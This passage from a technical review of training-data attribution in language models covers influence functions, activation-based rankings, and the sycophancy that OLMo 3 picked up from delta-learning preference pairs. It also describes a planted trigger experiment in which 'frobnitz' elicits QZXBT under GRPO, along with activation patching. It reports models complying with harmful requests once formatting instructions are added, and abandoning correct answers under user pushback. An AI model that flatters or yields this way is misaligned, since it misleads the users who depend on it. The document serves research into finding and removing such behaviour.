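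Removing the most helpful items had a far larger effect. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the top 30% as ranked by influence, accuracy fell to about 56%. It fell to chance when they ranked by gradient similarity instead, which is the same calculation without the inverse Hessian. Gradient similarity was no better than random choice at finding harmful items. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the curvature information in the Hessian helps distinguish a label that strongly conflicts with the rest of the data from one that is merely unusual.

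High scores can mislead in another way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, gave two small models some DPO training on 5,000 pairs and scored each pair by how well its gradient lined up with the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. A high score here means that the pair should help. They sorted the pairs into three equal groups and continued training on each group separately:

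- Low-scoring pairs made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected answers in a held-out test set.
- High-scoring pairs helped at first. Then the test loss rose again, because the model was widening its margin on a few test pairs and losing ground on many others.
- Pairs in the middle gave steady improvement.

They therefore proposed a truncated influence function, which keeps only the training pairs in the middle of the ranking. They argue that preferences are partly subjective, so the validation pairs are an imperfect guide, and the training pairs that fit them best may also fit their quirks.

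Scoring 5,000 pairs this way took ten hours for a model with one billion weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients with two quantities that need only a forward pass: the model's current margin between the two answers, and the difference in loss between the model and a copy trained on the validation data. Keeping pairs in the middle range of both left 50–64% of the data. Models trained on this subset won comparisons against their starting checkpoint 13.58% more often, on average, than models trained on everything. The selected pairs differed between models, but overlapped more within a model family than between families. Because a pair can help one model and harm another, reading the poem item is not enough to determine its value.

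These pruning studies aimed at general quality, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for particular habits of the people who labelled the data. They used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other, and they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of them active for each pair. They then had a language model describe each feature in words and used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicted the label, controlling for answer length.

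Refusals had the largest effect in the data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In the examples where the refusal feature was most active, one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer. Anthropic's data showed a preference for refusals.

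Movva and colleagues switched the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed within the margin of error. Random choice gives 25% on the safety benchmark, and before the change the reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Such a large effect from relabelling at most 1,000 human votes of one recognisable type is consistent with a concentrated cause.

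The word descriptions need careful interpretation. In another dataset, labellers strongly disfavoured answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the pairs, the researchers thought the labellers probably disfavoured these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could easily learn the dislike without learning that it depended on context. The method also uses embeddings from outside the reward model, so it describes the data but doesn't examine the reward model's internals.

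### A contamination that nobody planted

It is worth checking that preference training introduced a behaviour before searching preference pairs for its source. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested models before and after each stage of training on Anthropic's data. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements more than doubled, but most of the rise came when they learned to imitate the chosen answers, before any training on comparisons between answers.

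Xiao and Aranguri built this check into their method by comparing OLMo 2 checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. The behaviour they studied appears only after DPO. The model refuses a harmful request on its own, but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

To find the items responsible, they turned both the behaviour and the training data into directions in activation space. For a test prompt, they took an old answer from the checkpoint before DPO and a new answer from the checkpoint after it. They fed both through the checkpoint before DPO and averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each answer. Writing ā for this average:

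behaviour vector = ā(prompt, new answer) − ā(prompt, old answer)

Each feedback item gets a vector in the same way:

datapoint vector = ā(prompt, chosen answer) − ā(prompt, rejected answer)

The item's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The poem item's vector would run from the criticism to the "luminous" answer. If the business plan answer changes from sober to "superb", and praise is the main difference in both cases, the cosine will be high. The ranking assumes that training on an item moves the model along that item's vector.

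For the harmful behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the vectors from 150 prompts. They chose these from 8,000 because the model gave harmful answers to them only after DPO and only with the formatting instruction. They used layer 20, where adding the average vector to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers to such prompts from 0 to 29%. The vector had little effect on answers to harmful requests without a formatting instruction.

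All these activations come from a model that has not yet trained on any of the pairs. The ranking can therefore identify items whose contrast resembles the later change in behaviour, but it cannot show which weights DPO changed. The contrast is easy to read and to steer with at layer 20, but the changed weights could be in other layers.

To test their ranking, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and ran DPO again from the same starting checkpoint. They sampled 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts and used GPT-5-mini to judge which were harmful. With the training data unchanged, it judged 7.63% of the answers harmful. The table compares their ranking with an adapted version of LESS, a language model's ratings of how toxic each answer was, and random choice.

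| Harmful answers after retraining (%) | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Switched 3,000 | Switched 12,000 | Switched 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ranking | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradient ranking (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

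Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by more than 60%, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that these pairs caused much of the behaviour. The pairs at the top of the ranking were also plausible causes, since in them the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, had most likely scored compliance higher.

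The comparison between rankings is less clear. When 3,000 pairs are removed, the gradient ranking and the toxicity ratings both beat the activation ranking. When 12,000 are removed, the activation and gradient rankings are too close to separate. The published error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, and the three random removals differ by 1.5 points.

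With the gradient ranking, removing 30,000 pairs instead of 12,000 unexpectedly brought much of the behaviour back. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the list. But removing the additional 18,000 pairs at random should have left the rate near 3%, so those pairs may have included some that taught the model to refuse, or the difference may be due to variation between training runs.

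Switching the targeted labels lowered the rate to 1.66%, a reduction of 78%. As a control, switching 30,000 random labels lowered it to 4.96%, a reduction of 35%, so part of the gain came from disturbing preference training in general. Both the targeted and the random switches also lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs did not cause such a drop.

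Xiao and Aranguri achieved the biggest reduction with a cruder filter, removing every pair that involved any of the four source models, out of 20, that were most overrepresented among the chosen answers in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. With a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately, this filter reduced harmful answers to 1.17%. It also discarded at least 92,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the data, of which only 1,130 were in the top 3,000 because of those models' chosen answers.

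The same vectors can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri computed the cosines between hundreds of ordinary user prompts and hundreds of random training pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group concerned bold headings, and another concerned longer replies to greetings. They discovered the behaviour through a third group, which concerned harmful requests that the model had stopped refusing. People still had to read the groups and decide which ones mattered. On the newer OLMo 3, the procedure identified harmful role-play requests, and the rate of harmful answers to them rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO.

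### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The clearest failure of this approach also involved OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly. They then challenged the answer using one of 11 wordings, ranging from "Are you sure?" to flat contradiction. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model gave up its correct answer.

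When the user challenged an answer without naming an alternative, the model gave way 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it, and the rate stayed there through the final stage of training. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, the model gave way about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so there was almost no room for an increase.

Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were made without judging individual answers. For 125,000 prompts, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model usually being better. GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers for another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations.

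Blank and colleagues trained on the delta-learning pairs alone and got a sycophancy rate of 35% in one account of the results and 38% in another. Reversing every label in that subset cut the rate to 0.6%, so the labels on those pairs clearly have a large effect. However, the reversal changes more than sycophancy, because it trains the model to write like a much weaker one. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 58% to 39%, partly because many replies no longer contained a readable choice.

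The researchers read the data and found nothing that looked like the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and in only 11 did the researchers find the user correcting a fact, none of them sycophantic. A language model then rated every pair for agreement with the user. Chosen answers agreed slightly less often than rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. A labeller who checked the pairs one by one would have expected this data to reduce sycophancy.

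Blank and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in the models that wrote the answers, which they call teachers. If teacher C writes every chosen answer and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of C's probability of writing a given answer to R's. DPO then pushes the trained model towards whatever C does more than R, including habits that hardly show in any single answer. For sycophancy, they approximated this reward with the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates. Across models trained on different pairs of teachers from the same family, this log-ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy rates (R² = 0.76).

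| Teacher of chosen answers | Teacher of rejected answers | Teachers' sycophancy rates (%) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 and 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9 and 24.2 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 and 5.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 and 6.7 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
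| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 and 44.9 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 and 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates matters more than the chosen teacher's own rate. OLMo-2-7B is the most sycophantic teacher in the table, but using its answers as the chosen ones raised the trained model's rate by only about five points, because the teacher that supplied the rejected answers was sycophantic too.

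Teacher size could also explain the results. Larger teachers tend to be more sycophantic, so the trained model may be picking up something else that comes with a larger teacher. Two pairs of teachers can separate these explanations because the larger teacher in each pair is less sycophantic, but their results conflict. With the OLMo teachers, the trained model's sycophancy rate moved in the direction the log-ratio predicts. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, it followed size. Choosing the larger, slightly less sycophantic teacher doubled the rate to 24.5%, and the opposite choice halved it. The contrast between teachers matters in both cases, but the evidence that the effect comes from their difference in sycophancy is weaker than the overall fit suggests.

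Much of the effect also comes from the comparison between chosen and rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the chosen answers, the rate of the behaviour reached 21%. Six other training methods that use both answers matched or exceeded DPO's rate.

### How strong is the case for a diffuse cause?

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the dataset. They give three kinds of evidence, which vary in strength.

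They first ranked the pairs by activation, as Xiao and Aranguri had done, and removed up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy did not fall. However, they had changed the formula for the behaviour vector, taking the activations for the new answers from the checkpoint after DPO and those for the old answers from the checkpoint before it. Their vector therefore also includes all of DPO's other effects on the activations. When both checkpoints give the same answer to a question, the original formula gives a vector of zero, but the new one still includes those effects.

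Xiao and Aranguri had tried the mixed version and found it inferior. Steering with it produced harmful answers 19% of the time, compared with 29% for their own version. They never compared the two by retraining, and the vectors were similar, with cosines between 0.89 and 0.96, so the change may not have ruined the ranking. Still, a filter can fail because there is no minority to find or because the ranking missed it, and the altered formula makes the second explanation harder to rule out. Repeating the filter with the original formula would help to distinguish the two.

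The second kind of evidence uses logit-linear selection, a method that Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026. It needs no behaviour vector. The researcher writes a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that describes the behaviour, here an instruction to yield when someone disputes an answer. For each pair, the method measures how much this instruction changes the log-probability of each answer:

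weight = [shift(chosen) − shift(rejected)] / combined length of the two answers

Suppose an instruction to flatter raises the log-probability of the "luminous" answer by 4 and lowers that of the criticism by 2, and the two answers total 60 tokens. The poem item's weight is the difference between the two changes, 6, divided by 60, or 0.1. Training on pairs with high weights should push the model towards acting as if it had been given the instruction.

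Blank and colleagues compared training on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest weights to training on 25,000 random ones. The results did not differ with OLMo 3's training settings, and the gain was under 3% with the settings that the method's inventors recommend. On another preference dataset, the same method picked out pairs that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The weak result on the delta-learning pairs supports the diffuse reading better than the failed filter does, because the method works elsewhere and doesn't depend on the altered vector. The method could still have missed a minority of pairs whose effect is unrelated to how the model responds to that instruction.

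Finally, they trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs:

| Random delta-learning pairs used | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 | 27.3 |
| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |

Training on 75,000 of the 260,000 pairs roughly matches the official model's sycophancy rate of 32%, so removing more than 70% of the pairs can have little effect on sycophancy. This result is for a cut that drops all the GPT-judged pairs and keeps 60% of the delta-learning ones. The GPT-judged pairs alone produce less sycophancy (21%), so a random cut of the same size might well lower the rate.

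A smooth rise with sample size also doesn't show that the cause is diffuse. If 5,000 particular pairs were responsible, a random 40% sample would contain about 2,000 of them and a 60% sample about 3,000, so sycophancy could rise in much the same way. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 also persisted after researchers removed 30,000 random pairs, even though it had a cause they could find. Random samples show how redundant the data is, but learning whether the cause is concentrated requires comparing a targeted sample with a random one, as the logit-linear test did.

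The absence of visible examples, the effect of swapping teachers and the failure of logit-linear selection make a diffuse cause the most plausible account of OLMo 3's sycophancy, although the failed filter is only weak evidence. The remedy would then be to change how developers make the pairs. Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or a judge that picks from a large pool of models. Results from a second model family, Tülu 3, give this some support. Its developers used such a pool, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues regenerated its answers with the two Qwen teachers, the rate rose to 27.0%.

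### From thousands of items to one

Every retraining result here concerns a group of judgements. The OLMo 2 tests involved at least 3,000 pairs, and the smallest group that Min and colleagues relabelled had about 300. Nobody retrained a model without one particular judgement, because the effect would be too small to detect. Removing the top 3,000 pairs in the activation ranking lowered OLMo 2's rate of harmful answers by 2.5 percentage points, or an average of 0.0008 points per pair. With 12,000 sampled answers, chance moves the measured rate by about 0.24 points, some 300 times as much. A developer would have to sample billions of answers from each model to detect the average effect of one pair, and differences between training runs would still obscure it.

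The average also doesn't give any single pair's influence, because some of the 3,000 pairs may have had much more effect than others, some may have had none, and many probably duplicated one another, like the forty labellers' items. The poem item could rank near the top of such a list and belong to a group whose removal makes the model less flattering. That would be a good reason to correct the label, but it wouldn't show whether the model would have called the business plan superb without the poem item.

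## Planted-cause experiments in reinforcement learning

The experiments on preference data either stopped at a reward model or used DPO. The causal chain is longer in reinforcement learning. The poem item shifts the reward model's scores, the scores change the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning), and the changed policy writes different rollouts for the next round.

### A derivative through two models

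In principle, calculus can follow the poem item through both models. The first stage is the influence function again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, apply it to the reward model's weights, φ:

dφ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

H is now the Hessian of the reward model's loss.

The second stage asks how the best policy weights, θ, move when the reward model changes. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, derive this in the same way. Let J be the quantity that policy training maximises, such as the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. At the best θ the gradient of J is zero, and it has to stay zero as φ changes, so

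dθ/dφ = −(J_θθ)⁻¹ · J_θφ

J_θθ is the curvature of J with respect to the policy's weights. J_θφ has an entry for each pair of a policy weight and a reward-model weight, giving how fast the push on the first changes as the second moves. Multiplying the two stages gives

dθ/dε = (J_θθ)⁻¹ · J_θφ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

Read from the right, the expression first combines the item's gradient with the reward model's curvature to give the shift in the reward model. J_θφ converts that shift into a change in the policy's training gradient, and the policy's curvature determines how far its weights move. Taking the dot product of this weight change with the gradient of a behaviour, such as the log-probability of "superb", would give the poem item's influence on the business plan.

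Both derivations assume a single best set of weights, which large language models don't have. Ordinary influence functions rely on the same assumption. Chakraborty and colleagues ran their tests on simulated robots.

It is easier to see the size of the effect in probabilities than in weights. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a known formula, which *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives as

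π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the policy answers the business plan with "superb" 30% of the time and with a sober answer 70% of the time, and that leaving out the poem item would lower the reward for "superb" by 0.01. The probability of "superb" then falls to 0.28 if β is 0.1, and to 0.14 if β is 0.01. A weaker penalty makes the policy respond more strongly to small changes in the reward model. The formula describes an optimum that real training usually doesn't reach, and it does not include the model's weights.

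No published study appears to follow a single human judgement through both reward model training and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues, who tested models before and after each stage of training on Anthropic's preference data, came closest. They trained some of their models by reinforcement learning and tried to find which feedback items had changed behaviours such as agreement with stereotypes. They concluded that the reinforcement learning stage prevented them from attributing the policy's behaviour directly, so they estimated each item's influence on the reward model instead. Their test pairs were the policy's answers from before and after training, so the scores measure influence on the reward model's preference between those answers, but not on what the policy learned from the reward model. Li and colleagues also avoided retraining because of the compute it requires. They justify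 the influence formula by describing the losses as convex, but the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, not in the weights of a neural network.

Some developers retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the policy's answers, so the poem item also affects which pairs later labellers compare. Gauthier and colleagues show that in ordinary training the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and feedback on the resulting answers then reinforces those errors. They prevented this in a one-billion-weight model with a penalty based on TracIn.

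### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, works in rounds. The policy writes a buffer of rollouts, and the reward model scores them. A further network, the critic, predicts what score to expect. The advantage A measures how much better a rollout did than the critic predicted. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

where ρ is the rollout's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. If c is 0.2, a good rollout stops pushing once its probability has risen by 20%. The labeller's choice about the poem enters this formula only through A.

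Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes advantages without a critic. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers that score 0, 0, 0 and 8 get advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the last score were 1 instead of 8, the advantages would be the same. If all four scores were equal, the advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect on the weights.

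### Removing a rollout

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define the effect of removing one rollout from training. The first replays the run, keeping every later rollout as recorded and recomputing only the updates. The second lets the changed model generate new rollouts from that point on. The two effects are the same when the dataset is fixed, but in reinforcement learning they can have opposite signs, as Rege proves for a game with two choices and two rounds. A rollout that looks harmful on replay may therefore have helped. The gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy keeps every choice reasonably likely.

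Rege also proves that replaying recorded data can't close the gap in general, however many recordings there are. The gap can be closed if the model affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a frozen reward model seems to fit this description. But the correction multiplies probability ratios over all later rollouts, so it would probably be very noisy in a long run.

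Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided the problem by studying one round of PPO at a time. Within a round the rollouts already exist, so the data is fixed. They applied TracIn within each round, scoring each training record by how well its gradient lined up with the gradient of a target, either the log-probability of a chosen action or an estimate of expected reward. In a small grid-navigation game, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantages, which marked poor moves as good or good moves as poor.

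Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records before each update. Across six games and control tasks, this reached the performance of ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds. Removing records at random did worse than ordinary PPO. They also trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier for the reward. Filtering out about half the rollouts cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores do not account for anything after the current round.

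Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended the calculation across rounds. They track how removing one record shifts the weights:

new shift = A · (previous shift) + B · (shift at the start of the round)

In this formula, A is the factor I − ηH, which describes how later updates shrink or enlarge a shift, and B accounts for the policy generating different rollouts. In a simulated moon-landing game, some records that looked harmful within their own round proved helpful over several rounds.

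Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates by retraining simulated robots for two rounds with newly collected data. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, which are weak but higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Dropping B made almost no difference, which suggests that the change in rollouts mattered little over two rounds, though longer runs could be different. When used as a filter, the method needed on average 43% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO across six control tasks. It also reduced toxicity in the 2.7-billion-weight language model more than twice as fast as the filter from Hu and colleagues.

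Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied the same idea to reasoning. They scored each rollout by comparing its gradient with the gradient for a set of worked solutions, then dropped the rollouts with negative scores and gave more weight to those with higher scores. They tested five models with one to eight billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning, and found a statistically significant gain in 36 of 45 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B answered 68.3% of problems correctly with their method and 55.7% with ordinary PPO. Among rollouts with correct final answers, GPT-4o found faulty reasoning more often in those with negative scores.

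Part of this gain may come from the worked solutions, which give the filter information that the reward does not contain. The standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they may not capture differences between training runs. The reward depended on the final answer and used no human preference labels.

A filter that improves training is useful, but the improvement is weak evidence about what caused a particular behaviour. The filter could help by removing many kinds of noisy updates without finding the rollouts that taught the model to flatter. Testing whether it finds those rollouts requires a behaviour whose source the researcher already knows.

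### A planted trigger word

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The model was meant to write the nonsense string QZXBT whenever a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". The experiment and its controls form an open test suite called BehaviorTrace.

Training began with a warm-up of 200 supervised steps on ten examples that paired the two words. Without the warm-up, the model would almost never have written QZXBT, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that study this dependence by varying a target string's starting probability. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts each. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a program selected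 a random half of the rollouts and added 8 points to the score of any selected rollout that contained QZXBT. These boosted rollouts are the known cause that an attribution method should find.

Nautiyal repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each model on 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but did not ask for QZXBT. The models wrote QZXBT in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts. A program awarded the bonus, so the experiment has no labeller or reward model and tests only the step from scores to the policy.

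To test whether the boosted rollouts caused the behaviour, Nautiyal retrained without them in an earlier version of the experiment. The rate of QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. This is good evidence that the bonus caused part of the behaviour. Much of the rest came from the warm-up. On the first seed, the model still wrote QZXBT on about 65% of the test prompts without the boosted rollouts. The earlier version supports the main experiment only indirectly, because it applied the bonus throughout training and predates checks that later revealed an invalid run.

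### Gradient size and fluency

Nautiyal first computed one gradient per training step, so that all 16 rollouts in a step shared a score. Each method had to pick as many rollouts as had been boosted. The table shows the fraction of each method's picks that were correct on each of the three seeds.

| Ranking | All steps | Early steps with a non-zero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 0.40, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.46 |
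| TRAK-style | 0.40, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 |
| TracIn | 0.40, 0.39, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.45 |
| Expected by chance | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.43 |

Ranking steps by gradient size, with no information about QZXBT, roughly matches the score of 0.40 (chance is 0.09), so that score alone does not show success. In GRPO's advantage calculation, a group of rollouts with equal scores has no effect on the weights. The bonus makes scores unequal, so large gradients mark the steps where it was active. Every method found those steps, but none did clearly better than chance at picking the boosted rollouts within them. They had little room to do so, because even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only 0.55–0.58.

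Comparing rollouts within a step requires a separate gradient for each one. The training logs had kept only hashes of the texts, so Nautiyal sampled new rollouts from the checkpoint at step 100. Nautiyal again measured the AUC, this time for distinguishing rollouts with QZXBT from the others in their group. This tests whether a method can recognise rollouts that show the behaviour, which is easier than finding the ones from which the model learned it.

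Fluency, Nautiyal's term for the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, confounded this experiment. By step 100, 82% to 93% of rollouts contained QZXBT, so a rollout without it was unusual for the model and had a low probability. Any measure of how typical a text is would therefore seem to detect QZXBT. On the third seed, fluency alone scored 0.72, while the best method based on gradient direction scored 0.67.

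Nautiyal controlled for this by subtracting the part of each score that fluency predicts, and by defining the behaviour's gradient using pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had QZXBT where the other had a neutral word.

| AUC (95% interval) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.57) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| Gradient size | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.62) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) |

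Direction works on seeds 1 and 2 but not on seed 0, while gradient size works on seeds 0 and 2 but not on seed 1. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to beat both chance and gradient size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met that standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide.

Nautiyal then sampled new rollouts from the seed 1 checkpoint. The AUC for direction dropped from 0.624 to 0.526, and the new confidence interval included 0.5, so the result was no longer positive even though the model's weights had not changed. The first interval did not account for this because it covered only variation within one set of rollouts. This matters beyond BehaviorTrace because a researcher who had stopped after the first set would have reported a positive result with an apparently sound confidence interval.

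One signal did appear on all three seeds. When Nautiyal took the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens, it aligned with the gradient for producing QZXBT in the model's own answers, with cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. The cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when the target instead put QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply. In a whole rollout, the many other tokens outweigh these few, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring entire answers. But some agreement is expected when both gradients come from producing the same token, and Nautiyal did not show that this signal can identify the boosted rollouts.

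### A checklist, and how far it reaches

Nautiyal turned these problems into checks for anyone who attributes behaviour in reinforcement learning:

- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Before setting a standard for success, work out the best score the set-up allows and the score expected by chance.
- Make sure the stored gradients cover the weights involved. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient and missed the trigger word entirely.
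- Define the target behaviour using text where it really occurs.
- Compare the method with fluency, and control for fluency in the results.
- Repeat the test with several seeds and several sets of rollouts.

Hu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both compared their filters with random filtering, which would not reveal an effect of gradient size. Their filters are less sensitive to gradient size than a ranking is, because they discard rollouts with negative scores and gradient size can't change a score's sign. It can still affect the extra weight that Shu and colleagues give to high-scoring rollouts.

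BehaviorTrace covers only one small model, one algorithm and one artificial trigger. The gradient-size problem depends on how GRPO scales advantages and may differ under PPO or DPO. Nautiyal tested only one type of estimator on individual rollouts, at one checkpoint, and removed only the linear part of fluency's effect. Because of the supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour rather than creating it. A simple text search for QZXBT would find nearly all the boosted rollouts, so the experiment can expose faults in attribution methods but can't show how useful those methods would be for a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as flattery.

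A planted bonus also rewards the behaviour directly, and real training may not. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how traits that the reward doesn't target can spread during reinforcement learning. Its model recovers the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and how much more likely training makes each rollout. The paper's estimates closely tracked the traits of language models during GRPO. If a reward model favours long answers, and the policy's long answers also tend to flatter, flattery will increase even if no labeller rewarded it. The feedback items responsible would be those that favoured length, and a search for items that reward flattery would miss them.

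## Interventions on activations and weights

To find which parts of a model produce a behaviour, researchers change the trained model's activations or weights and see how its answer changes. Retraining without chosen feedback items does not identify those parts.

Interventions mostly change attention heads and MLPs. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and one MLP, which processes each position separately using thousands of simple units called neurons. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the residual stream.

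| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output, set to zero or to an average | Text, weights | The answer depends on the component |
| Activation patching | A component's output, copied from a run on another text | Text, weights | The component carries the difference between the texts |
| Path patching | What one component passes to one later component | Text, weights, all other routes | This route carries the difference |
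| Steering | The activations, by adding or removing a direction | Text, weights | The direction can influence the answer |
| Cross-checkpoint patching | Activations, copied from another checkpoint | Text, receiving model's weights | The difference between checkpoints is present at this point |
| Weight swapping | A component's weights, copied from another checkpoint | Text, all other weights | The new weights can produce part of the difference |
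| Weight editing | Some weights, set to newly calculated values | Text, all other weights | Changing these weights can control the answer |

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest test, but its results can be hard to interpret. A head might matter to the business plan answer only because it detects that the text is in English. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend activation patching in most cases. It compares two texts that differ in one respect, which excludes the effects of whatever they share.

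Here is an example with invented numbers. A model praises a flawed business plan when the user writes "my plan" and criticises it when the user writes "her plan". An engineer measures the model's score for "superb" minus its score for "flawed". The difference is +3 for "my plan" and −1 for "her plan", a gap of 4. To test one attention head, the engineer does the following:

1. Run the model on "my plan" and save the head's output.
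2. Run it on "her plan", replace the head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual. The difference rises from −1 to +2, which restores 75% of the gap.
3. Do the reverse, putting the head's "her plan" output into the "my plan" run. The difference falls only from +3 to +2.5, or 12.5% of the gap.

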